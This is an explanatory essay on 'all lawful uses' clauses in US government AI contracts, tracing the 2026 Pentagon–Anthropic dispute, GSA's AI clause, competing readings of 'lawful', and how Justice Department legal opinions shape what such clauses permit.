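# "All lawful uses" clauses in government AI contracts when the government interprets the law

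## The demand that AI be available for all lawful uses

An all-lawful-uses clause is a contract term that lets a customer use an artificial intelligence (AI) system for anything the law permits. Variants include "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes." In early 2026, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) openly disputed the clause with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The department wanted the clause in all its contracts for AI. Anthropic would not accept it without two exceptions, and the department moved to shut the company out of its systems.

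A supplier that signs an all-lawful-uses clause with a government department accepts a limit that the department helps to set. Promises to use a product lawfully are routine between private parties, and if a bank breaks one, an outside regulator or court decides what the law required. When the customer is a government department, its own lawyers initially decide what the law allows it to do, and they sometimes keep their reasoning secret. In intelligence matters, the court that reviews them usually sits in secret too.

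### Usage policies and what the clause does to them

AI companies ordinarily set their own limits in a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the company's AI, whether or not it is legal. Some of these prohibitions repeat the criminal law, but others go well past it. Until January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbade "military and warfare" uses of its models, although no American law stops an army from using a chatbot. OpenAI then removed the prohibition, which it was free to do because the supplier writes the policy.

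The policy is part of the terms the customer accepts, so a customer who ignores it is in breach and may lose access. The supplier also builds some of the policy into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests and running filters that block them. An all-lawful-uses clause has to address both the terms and the product to have its full effect, because a contractual right to make a request is of little use if the product still blocks it.

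*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows most clearly how a drafter might do this. It is a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the civilian government. Under the draft, the contractor grants the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, so the supplier's usage policy no longer works as a contractual limit. The draft also bars the system itself from refusing to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

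GSA then qualified the no-refusal rule by stating that it did not require the supplier to retrain the model or change its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. On a natural reading, the supplier would have had to switch off its filters but could have left in place any reluctance it had trained into the model. A contracting officer would have had no obvious way to tell which of the two had caused a refusal.

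Much government software arrives through resellers and integrators. GSA covered these sales by making the contractor responsible for the conduct of any "Service Provider" whose AI it supplied, even though that company had signed nothing with the government. A reseller could therefore agree to terms that overrode an AI developer's usage policy. The agency and the contractor could still agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so an agency could have accepted a named prohibition (a term forbidding a described use even where it is legal).

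The twelve terms GSA defined at the start of the draft included "Data" and "Contractor" but not "lawful". The clause also had no procedure of its own for settling disagreements about whether a purpose was lawful.

### From the July 2025 agreements to the January memo

In July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to develop AI workflows for important national security missions, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The contracts stayed out of public view for more than a year, until The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported from those papers that each contract was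 worth up to $200 million and that each company agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the department now runs on its classified networks.

Anthropic was by then well established in those networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first frontier AI company to put models on them, and that the military and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He added that the company's contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

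Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the department's policy in writing on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memorandum to its senior leadership titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Most of the strategy memo concerns speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and planned to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every level of classification. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026), where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what the people responsible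 for it intend.

The passage on lawful use comes near the end, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". To that end, he gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees procurement, 180 days (until 8 July 2026) to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract under which the department buys AI services.

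The sentence about models and the order about contracts set different requirements. A company could sign the contract language and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful tasks, and Hegseth evidently wanted to rule out both contractual limits and model refusals. He did not define "lawful" in the six pages or say who would decide a doubtful case. That is unremarkable for an internal instruction, because everyone who received it already had a lawyer to ask, but a supplier reading the same phrase in a contract has no such lawyer inside the department.

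### The February ultimatum

By the last week of February, the Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic for months. Its officials sent the company what they called their best and final offer on the night of Wednesday 25 February, according to a CBS News report that Common Dreams relayed. Fortune (2026) reported that the department was threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract and take other drastic steps by that Friday. Amodei described two of these steps. One was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which bars its use in them. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to force the removal of the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger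 to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. His statement was narrower than the publicity around it might suggest. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He also recognised the department's right to choose a different contractor and offered to help with the handover.

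Amodei defended the two exceptions on different grounds. His case against fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop, was mostly technical. He argued that current AI systems are too unreliable for the job, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability. His case against mass surveillance of Americans was about the law itself. Where such surveillance is legal, he wrote, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with what AI can do. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do so for very many people at once. Legislators had no reason to forbid this when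 they were writing rules for an agency with a limited number of analysts.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) summarises the department's position as being that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes" without constraint. The argument behind this position is that Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and its commanders and civilian leaders choose within those limits. On this view, a vendor that can veto a lawful operation has taken over their decision. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth also made the practical argument, which he later pressed in court, that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

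The department also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a social media post quoted by DW that the military had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)" and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Parnell's parenthetical description of mass surveillance as illegal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's example. If "mass surveillance" means reading the whole population's private messages without warrants, Parnell could fairly call it illegal, and a clause that permits only lawful uses already prohibits it. But the term could also cover buying location and browsing records in bulk and having a model piece them together, which Amodei says is legal today and the same clause would therefore permit. A spokesman could sincerely disclaim mass surveillance in the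 first sense while the department's lawyers approved the second. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous" in practice.

If the department had no interest in either use, it may have refused to write the exceptions down because it objected to the supplier having any say at all. That explanation best fits its stated position. Anthropic read the drafts less charitably. A spokesperson told Fortune that the department had paired its compromise wording with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The department did not immediately answer Fortune's request for comment.

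### After the break

As the Friday deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the classified networks. The terms combined "all lawful purposes" with some stated restrictions. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations. A federal judge in San Francisco struck one down in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The department had made agreements with further companies in May.

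By September the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. Users of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, were by then working with models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects the department if one falls behind, and it also makes a supplier that holds out for an exception easier to replace.

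Civilian agencies have been more hesitant. GSA issued its draft clause, with the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, on 6 March 2026, and companies objected strongly. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, which applies to contractors that process government data through large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revision replaced the earlier licence with one tied to the purposes and scope of work of the particular contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the revised terms, an agency that buys a model to answer questions about benefits would need a new order before using it for investigations, and the supplier would have a chance to refuse.

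GSA put a final version into effect on 19 October 2026 through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before it completes a formal rulemaking. The clause therefore works as policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may suspend its use of a model at any time, and the contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. The final clause also overrides any of the contractor's policies and terms of service that conflict with it (the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). How often it overrides a usage policy will depend on the scope of what the government has bought.

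### Who makes the rules, and who reads them first

The law that applies to a government agency is a hierarchy that ranges from rules at the top that are very hard to change to rules at the bottom that an official can change in an afternoon. Both sides in the February dispute spoke of "the law" as if it were one thing.

Two bodies outside the agencies help interpret these rules. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issues opinions telling the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, rules on government requests to conduct surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). It usually hears only from the government, and most of its rulings are classified.

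| Rule | Example | Who can change it | Who interprets it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment, against unreasonable searches and seizures | Two-thirds of each house of Congress, then three-quarters of the states | Agency lawyers and the OLC, until a case reaches a court |
| Statute | FISA | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Agency lawyers and the OLC; the FISA court where the government needs its approval |
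| Executive order | Executive Order 12333 (1981), on intelligence activities | The president alone | White House and agency lawyers, and the OLC |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems | The secretary of defense or the deputy secretary | The department's general counsel |
| Internal procedure | An office's rules on who may search a database, and for what | The head of the office, or anyone above | The office's own managers and lawyers |

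Only changes to the Constitution or a statute need the consent of anyone outside the executive branch. The country last amended its Constitution in 1992, and Congress can take years to settle a contested surveillance bill. The president and the president's appointees can change lower-level rules on their own. Some department rules need a second approval, but it can come from another appointee. For instance, the attorney general, who serves the same president, must approve the procedures under which military intelligence units handle information about Americans.

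Rules not set by statute can change quickly. In the January memo that ordered the "any lawful use" language, Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" that slow down experiments and fielding, and told the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. A company that was reassured by a directive or a testing rule when it signed its contract could find the rule waived months later, even though the contract had not changed and every use was still lawful.

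The last column of the table matters at least as much as the third. On every rung, government lawyers are the first to decide what a rule means for a planned operation. Courts sometimes overrule them, but a court outside the FISA system generally needs someone to bring a case, and it is hard to sue over undisclosed surveillance. The AI supplier has no role on any rung, and may never learn which operation its model served, let alone which reading of the law permitted it.

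The government has to obey the Constitution and the statutes whether or not a contract says so. It is unclear what a contractual promise to obey the law adds when the government also interprets the law.

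## What "lawful" can mean in a supply contract

A contractual promise to obey the law mainly adds a remedy. If an agency uses an AI model to search someone's records in violation of the Fourth Amendment, the supplier generally cannot sue, because the right belongs to the person searched. But if the agency has promised to keep its uses lawful, the supplier can treat the same search as a breach of contract. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, draws this distinction in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). She argues that repeating the law in a contract can change the consequences when the government breaks it, even if it may not change the law itself.

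How much the remedy is worth depends on what counts as unlawful. In an all-lawful-uses clause the word "lawful" has at least four possible meanings:

- On the court reading, a use is lawful if an independent court would hold that it is, once every appeal is over.
- On the good-faith reading, a use is lawful if the customer's own lawyers honestly believe that it is.
- On the signing-date reading, a use is lawful if the rules in force on the day the parties signed permitted it.
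- On the until-forbidden reading, a use is lawful until a court forbids it.

A drafter could specify any of these readings in a sentence, but published clauses tend not to. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause permitting use "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", followed by limits that mostly refer back to existing statutes and policies. The company's leaders have described the deal in ways that fit different readings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that interpreting the law is not OpenAI's job, which fits the good-faith reading. But he has also said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the department thought of their legality, which conflicts with that reading. In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he did not know how to reconcile the two statements. One of Altman's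 colleagues said the company had meant the law as it stood at signing. The full contract may settle the matter, but the government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight" in the papers Biddle reported on.

### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

Under the court reading, a judge decides whether a use was lawful and need not accept the opinion of the department's lawyers. If the lawyers were wrong, the use was a breach from its first day, even if they sincerely believed it was lawful. A supplier alleging a breach would ordinarily have to prove that the use was illegal. The weakness of this reading is that the answer remains uncertain until the last appeal is decided, and many national security questions never get a hearing.

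The good-faith reading leaves the decision with the department's lawyers. To challenge it, the supplier has to show that the lawyers did not believe their own advice. That is much harder than showing that they made a mistake, and the best evidence would be internal memoranda that the government can often withhold as privileged or classified. A serious argument for accepting this is that a military operation cannot wait for an appeals court, so somebody has to decide beforehand. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael restating the department's objection to a supplier's veto. That objection has less force against the court reading, under which the company does not have the final say either.

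In day-to-day operations, the until-forbidden reading looks much like the good-faith reading, because under both the department acts before any court rules. But the until-forbidden reading would let a department go ahead with a use its own lawyers thought was probably illegal, as long as no court had stopped it. Under this reading, a supplier could prove a breach only by producing a court ruling.

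Few contracts would openly adopt the until-forbidden reading, but a contract that adopted the court reading could have much the same effect in practice, because illegality is hard to prove. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, argues that a customer does not breach a lawful-purpose clause by doing something "only arguably illegal". According to the paper, very little in national security is definitely illegal, because courts have decided so few cases, and fewer still about new technology. One of its examples is stationing autonomous drones around the world with orders to attack a country's leader if the drones determine that this would serve American interests. The author thinks this should be illegal but that the department would have a respectable argument that it is not. Anyone who sued to find out would have to show a personal injury and a dispute ripe for decision,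 and persuade the judge that the question was not one for the political branches. A supplier suing on its own contract might have less trouble showing an injury, but it would still need to know about the use and then prove it unlawful with hardly any precedents to cite.

The signing-date reading determines which rules apply but not who interprets them, so a contract that adopts it must also use one of the other readings to settle who does. The supplier must prove what the rules were on the signing date, which is easy for a published directive but may be impossible for a classified procedure.

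*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that American courts usually read "lawful" in a contract to mean lawful when the parties perform it, not when they sign it. The paper cites *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a railway had given an injured couple free passes for life in 1871. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement although it had been valid when made. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) is closer to an AI contract. Savings banks had agreed to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations, and according to Howard and Versweyveld, the Court took this as a duty to obey new laws as they took effect. Parties who want the old rules to govern write a freezing clause, which says that the law as of a given date applies. Such clauses appear mostly in international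 investment agreements, and the experts they consulted had never seen one in US government procurement.

Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a court would enforce a freezing clause against the government, but the cases they cite are weaker support for this point. *Mottley* concerned a new law that prohibited what the contract promised. If the law instead becomes more permissive, a department can obey it and still keep a stricter promise, because it doesn't have to do everything the law allows. In *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks about how regulators would treat them, even though Congress had been free to change the rules. Clear drafting could therefore probably give the signing-date reading some force, at least as a claim for money, though the word "lawful" alone almost certainly does not.

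Whichever reading applies, the disputed use will normally continue while the parties argue. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment" and explains that, under ordinary federal contracts, the supplier typically has to keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. The Pentagon made its July 2025 agreements with the four AI companies as "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the standard purchasing rules. The Contract Disputes Act, contractors' usual route for claims, does not cover these, so a supplier has only the procedures it negotiated.

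OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Termination would stop future uses but would not remedy the one that prompted it. A supplier may also be unable to terminate. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running until the government had a replacement. A term suspending any disputed use until an independent party ruled on it would probably protect a supplier better than any definition of "lawful".

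### Hart's scorer

Even if the department's lawyers nearly always have the last word in practice, "lawful" does not necessarily mean whatever they say. The eighteenth-century bishop Benjamin Hoadly would have disagreed, since he said that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver, and not the person who wrote it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), by comparing courts to the scorer in a game.

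Players can keep score themselves, and honest players mostly agree. To settle disputes quickly, they may appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. Suppose the scorer records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved. The run counts despite the players' objections, but the scorer has still made a mistake, because the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer's job is to apply it. The statement "the score is what the scorer says it is" identifies whose ruling counts but does not explain how to score.

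Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. A scorer in that game could never be wrong, because no other rule would determine the correct score.

For Hart, the two games differ because an ordinary rule has a core of settled meaning, though its edges are uncertain. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, so an official who has to rule on the toy must make a choice. The core leaves no such choice, and anyone who knows the rule can use the core to judge the official's rulings. Hart therefore says that finality does not abolish the rules, since a ruling can bind everyone and still be incorrect by a standard that the scorer did not make. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart never denied that judges have discretion or that they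 make law at the edges, but he did deny that this turns judging into scorer's discretion.

Judging by its words, an all-lawful-uses clause sets up the ordinary game, because "lawful" refers to a standard that the customer's lawyers can misapply. To create scorer's discretion, the contract would have to permit "any use the department determines to be lawful", without requiring the determination to be reasonable or honest. Even the good-faith reading doesn't create that discretion, since the lawyers must at least try to get the law right. They are like a player who honestly keeps score in a game that doesn't yet have an official scorer.

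The comparison makes the clause look better than it is in some respects, though. Hart's scorer belongs to neither team, while a department's lawyers work for the side that wants a favorable answer. Hart was also writing about courts of last resort, whereas a court can reject an agency's legal opinion, so that opinion is final only if no case reaches a court. And his argument relies on a core of settled meaning, which may be small in national security law if the former CIA lawyer is right about how little the courts have decided. A department could follow the settled law honestly and still find that the law was uncertain on most of what it wanted to do.

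When the government keeps its interpretation of a law secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether the law still binds it. Hart thought that a rule binding judges exists only while most of them follow it and most people treat a departure from it as wrong. In his example, a game of cricket survives a few bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players accept them, the game turns into "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. Players can object only to rulings they hear about, and only the few officials with access to a secret interpretation can criticise it.

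### Four test cases

The readings agree about most uses, such as the Pentagon using a chatbot to summarise maintenance manuals. They differ when the law or its interpretation changes after the contract is in place, which can happen in four main ways.

In case A, agency lawyers give a statutory word a new meaning while the statute stays the same. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, showed how this might work after OpenAI added a promise to its contract that the department would not use its AI for "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring" of Americans. Writing as an "evil" general counsel in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that FISA uses "surveillance" as a technical term for acquiring the contents of communications, so having a model analyse purchased location data is not surveillance. He also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single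 query about who had a Samsung phone near a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March is neither. Carson was interpreting a contract, but a lawyer can do the same with a statute by choosing whichever established meaning suits the client. He asked himself whether anyone would really argue this and answered "Maybe", adding that officials have mostly acted in good faith.

In Case B, a department rewrites its own directive to permit more. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which had anonymous contributors, found no statute specifically regulating autonomous weapons, which leaves the directive as the main constraint.

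In case C, a secret court, such as the FISA court, agrees with the government that a statute covers more than its text suggests. The supplier does not know the ruling exists.

Case D is Congress changing the statute, either to permit more or to permit less.

The table shows whether an all-lawful-uses clause would permit the newly disputed use in each case.

| Case | Court reading | Good-faith reading | Signing-date reading | Until-forbidden reading |
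|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lawyers give a statutory word a new meaning | Only if the courts would finally accept that meaning | Yes, if the lawyers sincerely hold it | Unclear, because the text is the same as at signing | Yes, until a court rejects it |
| B: the department loosens its directive | Yes, if the new directive is consistent with higher law | Yes, if the lawyers believe the new directive is valid | No, if the old directive was binding and ruled the use out | Yes, until a court finds the use or the directive unlawful |
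| C: a secret court approves a broad reading | For now, though a higher court could disagree | Yes, if the lawyers sincerely agree | Probably, because a court's ruling declares what the statute already meant | Yes |
| D: Congress permits more | Yes, if the new statute is constitutional | Yes, if the lawyers believe the statute is valid | No, if the old statute ruled the use out | Yes, until a court strikes the statute down |
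| D: Congress permits less | No, once the new statute takes effect | No, unless the lawyers honestly find room in the new text | Yes under the contract, but the statute overrides it | Yes under the contract, until a court applies the new statute |

A supplier worried that the department will reinterpret an existing rule (case A) needs an independent interpreter. Fixing the date of the applicable rules does not help much, because the department's lawyers can say that the wording always had the meaning they have just given it. If the worry is a new directive (case B), only a fixed date preserves the earlier limit, because an independent court would apply the new directive as readily as the old one. A contract meant to cover both cases would have to name the version of each rule that applies and say who interprets it.

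Case C is awkward for anyone who relies on courts, because a court has already ruled. Under the court reading, a higher court could still disagree, but the government has no reason to appeal when it is the only party and has won.

### Misread law and permissive law

Critics of all-lawful-uses clauses often conflate two complaints. One is that the government's lawyers will misread the law and permit what it forbids. The other is that they will read it correctly, but the law itself will permit too much. Misreading is the danger in cases A and C. In case B, and when Congress loosens a statute, the supplier's model may do something that was prohibited when the supplier signed, even if everyone interprets the rules correctly.

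Anthropic's objection on surveillance was mostly that the law permits too much, as Amodei's example of purchased data showed. Mowshowitz says that courts would uphold some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to exclude. If so, even reading "lawful" as courts would, the strictest test of whether the government has understood the law, would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. OpenAI answered the same concern by citing the department's view that mass domestic surveillance is illegal. That answer, like Parnell's statement, leaves open what counts as mass domestic surveillance.

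The two complaints are hard to separate when a rule's wording is flexible. Astral Codex Ten notes that the US government has described "appropriate" in the directive on autonomous weapons as a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon and situation. A department lawyer who decided that very little human judgment was appropriate for some weapon might not be misreading the directive, since it leaves that decision to the department.

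Misreading and permissive law also call for different remedies. Publishing legal opinions, or letting an independent body review them, would help against misreading but would not change permissive law. That requires a new statute or, between the parties to a contract, a named prohibition. But somebody has to interpret a named prohibition too, and Carson's imaginary general counsel evaded the wording of one.

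## Legal opinions written inside the executive branch

The OLC could overrule a real general counsel who argued as Carson's imaginary one did. It takes questions that are important enough or that agencies disagree about, and its answers usually settle what the whole executive branch may do. The office has about two dozen lawyers and keeps much of its national security work out of public view, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump's Power Grabs* (2026). An OLC opinion could therefore change what an all-lawful-uses clause permits without the AI supplier learning that anyone had requested an opinion.

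### How an opinion comes about

The Judiciary Act of 1789 made the attorney general the government's legal adviser, and the attorney general has delegated that task to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The office's *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) rules out advice to Congress, the courts and private parties, so an AI company cannot ask the OLC whether a use it is worried about would be lawful.

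Requests to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually come from an agency's general counsel or the White House counsel's office. They include the facts and often the requester's own view of the law. A staff lawyer drafts an answer under one of the office's deputies, while the office collects views from other agencies with a stake in the question. Another deputy reviews the draft, and the head of the office or a deputy signs it. An agency that dislikes the plan may argue against it, but nobody is assigned to do so, as opposing counsel would be in court. Much of the office's advice doesn't go through this process, because its lawyers also answer questions in meetings, by phone and by email.

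*Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* requires the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) to give "candid, independent, and principled advice", even when policymakers want a different answer. OLC lawyers are supposed to give the answer they think is correct, whereas a private lawyer may offer the best available argument for what a client wants to do. Dawn Johnsen (2009), a former acting head of the office, told senators that in 2004 she had brought together 19 former OLC lawyers to write down ten such principles, drawn from the office's nonpartisan traditions.

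In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who was then running the office, told its lawyers to avoid broad, abstract opinions and judgments on past conduct. According to emptywheel's *Steven Bradbury Breaking His Own Rules Even as He Writes Them* (2010), a post on a national security blog, he broke both rules that same month in a memo on CIA interrogation. No body outside the Justice Department routinely checks whether the office has met its standard.

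No statute requires agencies to follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions. Ryan Watzel (2026), one of the office's senior career lawyers, attributes their authority to "custom and practice" in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Ryan Watzel*. He explains that agencies traditionally follow the office's advice on what they may lawfully do, then decide for themselves whether to do it. The office's 2010 guidance calls this "controlling advice". Agencies also have a practical reason to follow it, because the Justice Department represents most agencies in court, and an official who had ignored its advice could hardly count on its help.

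President Trump wrote the custom into Executive Order 14215, which he signed on 18 February 2025. Most of the order concerns independent regulatory agencies, but section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States in regulations, guidance or court unless the president or the attorney general authorises it. Section 7 does not name the OLC, but the office exercises the attorney general's authority when it gives advice.

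For an AI supplier, section 7 matters most when a department's own lawyers agree with the supplier. Suppose a Pentagon lawyer thinks a search of purchased data is illegal, but the attorney general has concluded it is legal. The lawyer can argue the point internally but cannot tell the supplier, on the department's behalf, that the search breaks the law. This undermines the good-faith reading of "lawful", because the lawyer who clears the operation may believe it is illegal. A court could still disagree with the attorney general, since an executive order does not bind judges.

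A later head of the office or the attorney general can withdraw an opinion. The president can also order officials to stop relying on it, as President Obama did in January 2009 with earlier advice on interrogation. David Barron (2009), in *Withdrawal of Office of Legal Counsel Opinion*, cited that order when he withdrew advice on CIA interrogation that June. Congress can override an opinion with a new statute and a court can reject its reasoning, but both need to know about the opinion first.

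The opinions also protect officials who rely on them. Jack Goldsmith, who led the office in 2003 and 2004, wrote in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that it could hand out "get-out-of-jail-free cards". The department that gave the advice also decides whether to bring federal charges, and it would have trouble charging someone for following that advice. A defendant could argue that due process forbids the government to punish conduct that its responsible officials had declared legal, and honest reliance on an opinion can also disprove criminal intent.

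This protection is weaker than a pardon. It covers only the conduct the opinion describes, and a later administration could argue that no reasonable officer would have believed the advice. Even so, in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had stayed within its advice in good faith, and an inquiry into some who may have exceeded that advice ended in 2012 without charges.

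### The 2002 interrogation memo

In the summer of 2002 the CIA wanted to know how harshly it could question Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. Federal law makes it a crime for an official abroad to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in custody. On 1 August Jay Bybee, then head of the OLC, signed a memo to the White House counsel that his deputy John Yoo had mostly written. The memo interpreted "severe" to cover physical pain only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and psychological harm only if it lasted for months or years.

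Yoo and Bybee took the comparison with organ failure from statutes on medical benefits. Those statutes list severe pain as a possible symptom of an emergency, meaning a condition that could seriously damage the body without prompt treatment. They do not define severe pain, and a toothache can be severe without threatening an organ. The two lawyers also argued that the Constitution barred Congress from applying the torture statute to interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. They did not discuss *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the best-known Supreme Court ruling against a president who claimed wartime powers that Congress had not given him.

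The memo stayed secret for 22 months. Journalists obtained it in June 2004, weeks after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison appeared, and Goldsmith withdrew it that month. By his own account, he had decided much earlier that it was unsound, but he had not replaced it when it leaked. His successor, Daniel Levin, wrote the replacement, as Yin notes in a law review article on the office.

Levin dropped the organ-failure standard in December 2004, but he wrote in a footnote that he had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not think any of their conclusions would change. In May 2005, Bradbury again approved the CIA's harshest methods, including waterboarding. Withdrawing the memo changed the government's reasoning far more than what interrogators could do. The Justice Department's ethics office later found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional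 misconduct, but a senior career official overruled the finding in January 2010 and said they had instead shown poor judgment.

### The boat-strike memo and its litigation

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs. It later extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific, and by 30 September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026). The government says the strikes are lawful but has not released the OLC memo that explains why.

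*Opinion & Order* (2026), a ruling by Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, sets out the sequence of events. Trump authorised force against designated criminal groups on 25 July 2025. Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on 5 August, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The OLC issued its memo on 5 September, three days after the first strike. Watzel explains the delay by saying the office had already given its advice several weeks earlier, at a meeting with lawyers from the White House, the National Security Council and three other agencies. The memo recorded that advice and explained it in more detail.

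According to Particle.news' *DOJ Overruled SOUTHCOM JAG on Boat Strike Legality as Pentagon Denies Objections*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, the senior lawyer at US Southern Command warned in August that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings, but the OLC overruled him. Pentagon spokesman Parnell denied that any lawyer at the Pentagon or the command had raised objections. If the report is right, the OLC in Washington overrode the officer whose advice would normally have decided whether the operation went ahead.

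Outsiders know the memo's reasoning only secondhand. According to The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025), the office treated the drugs rather than the people as the target and promised legal immunity to the personnel involved. Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes* cites a New York Times report that the memo is about 40 pages long, treats the campaign as part of an armed conflict and relies on Trump's own statements. Members of Congress read it in November 2025. One senator, quoted in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". If the senator is right, a supplier could not have relied on the word "lawful" in its contract to prevent its model from being used to choose the boats.

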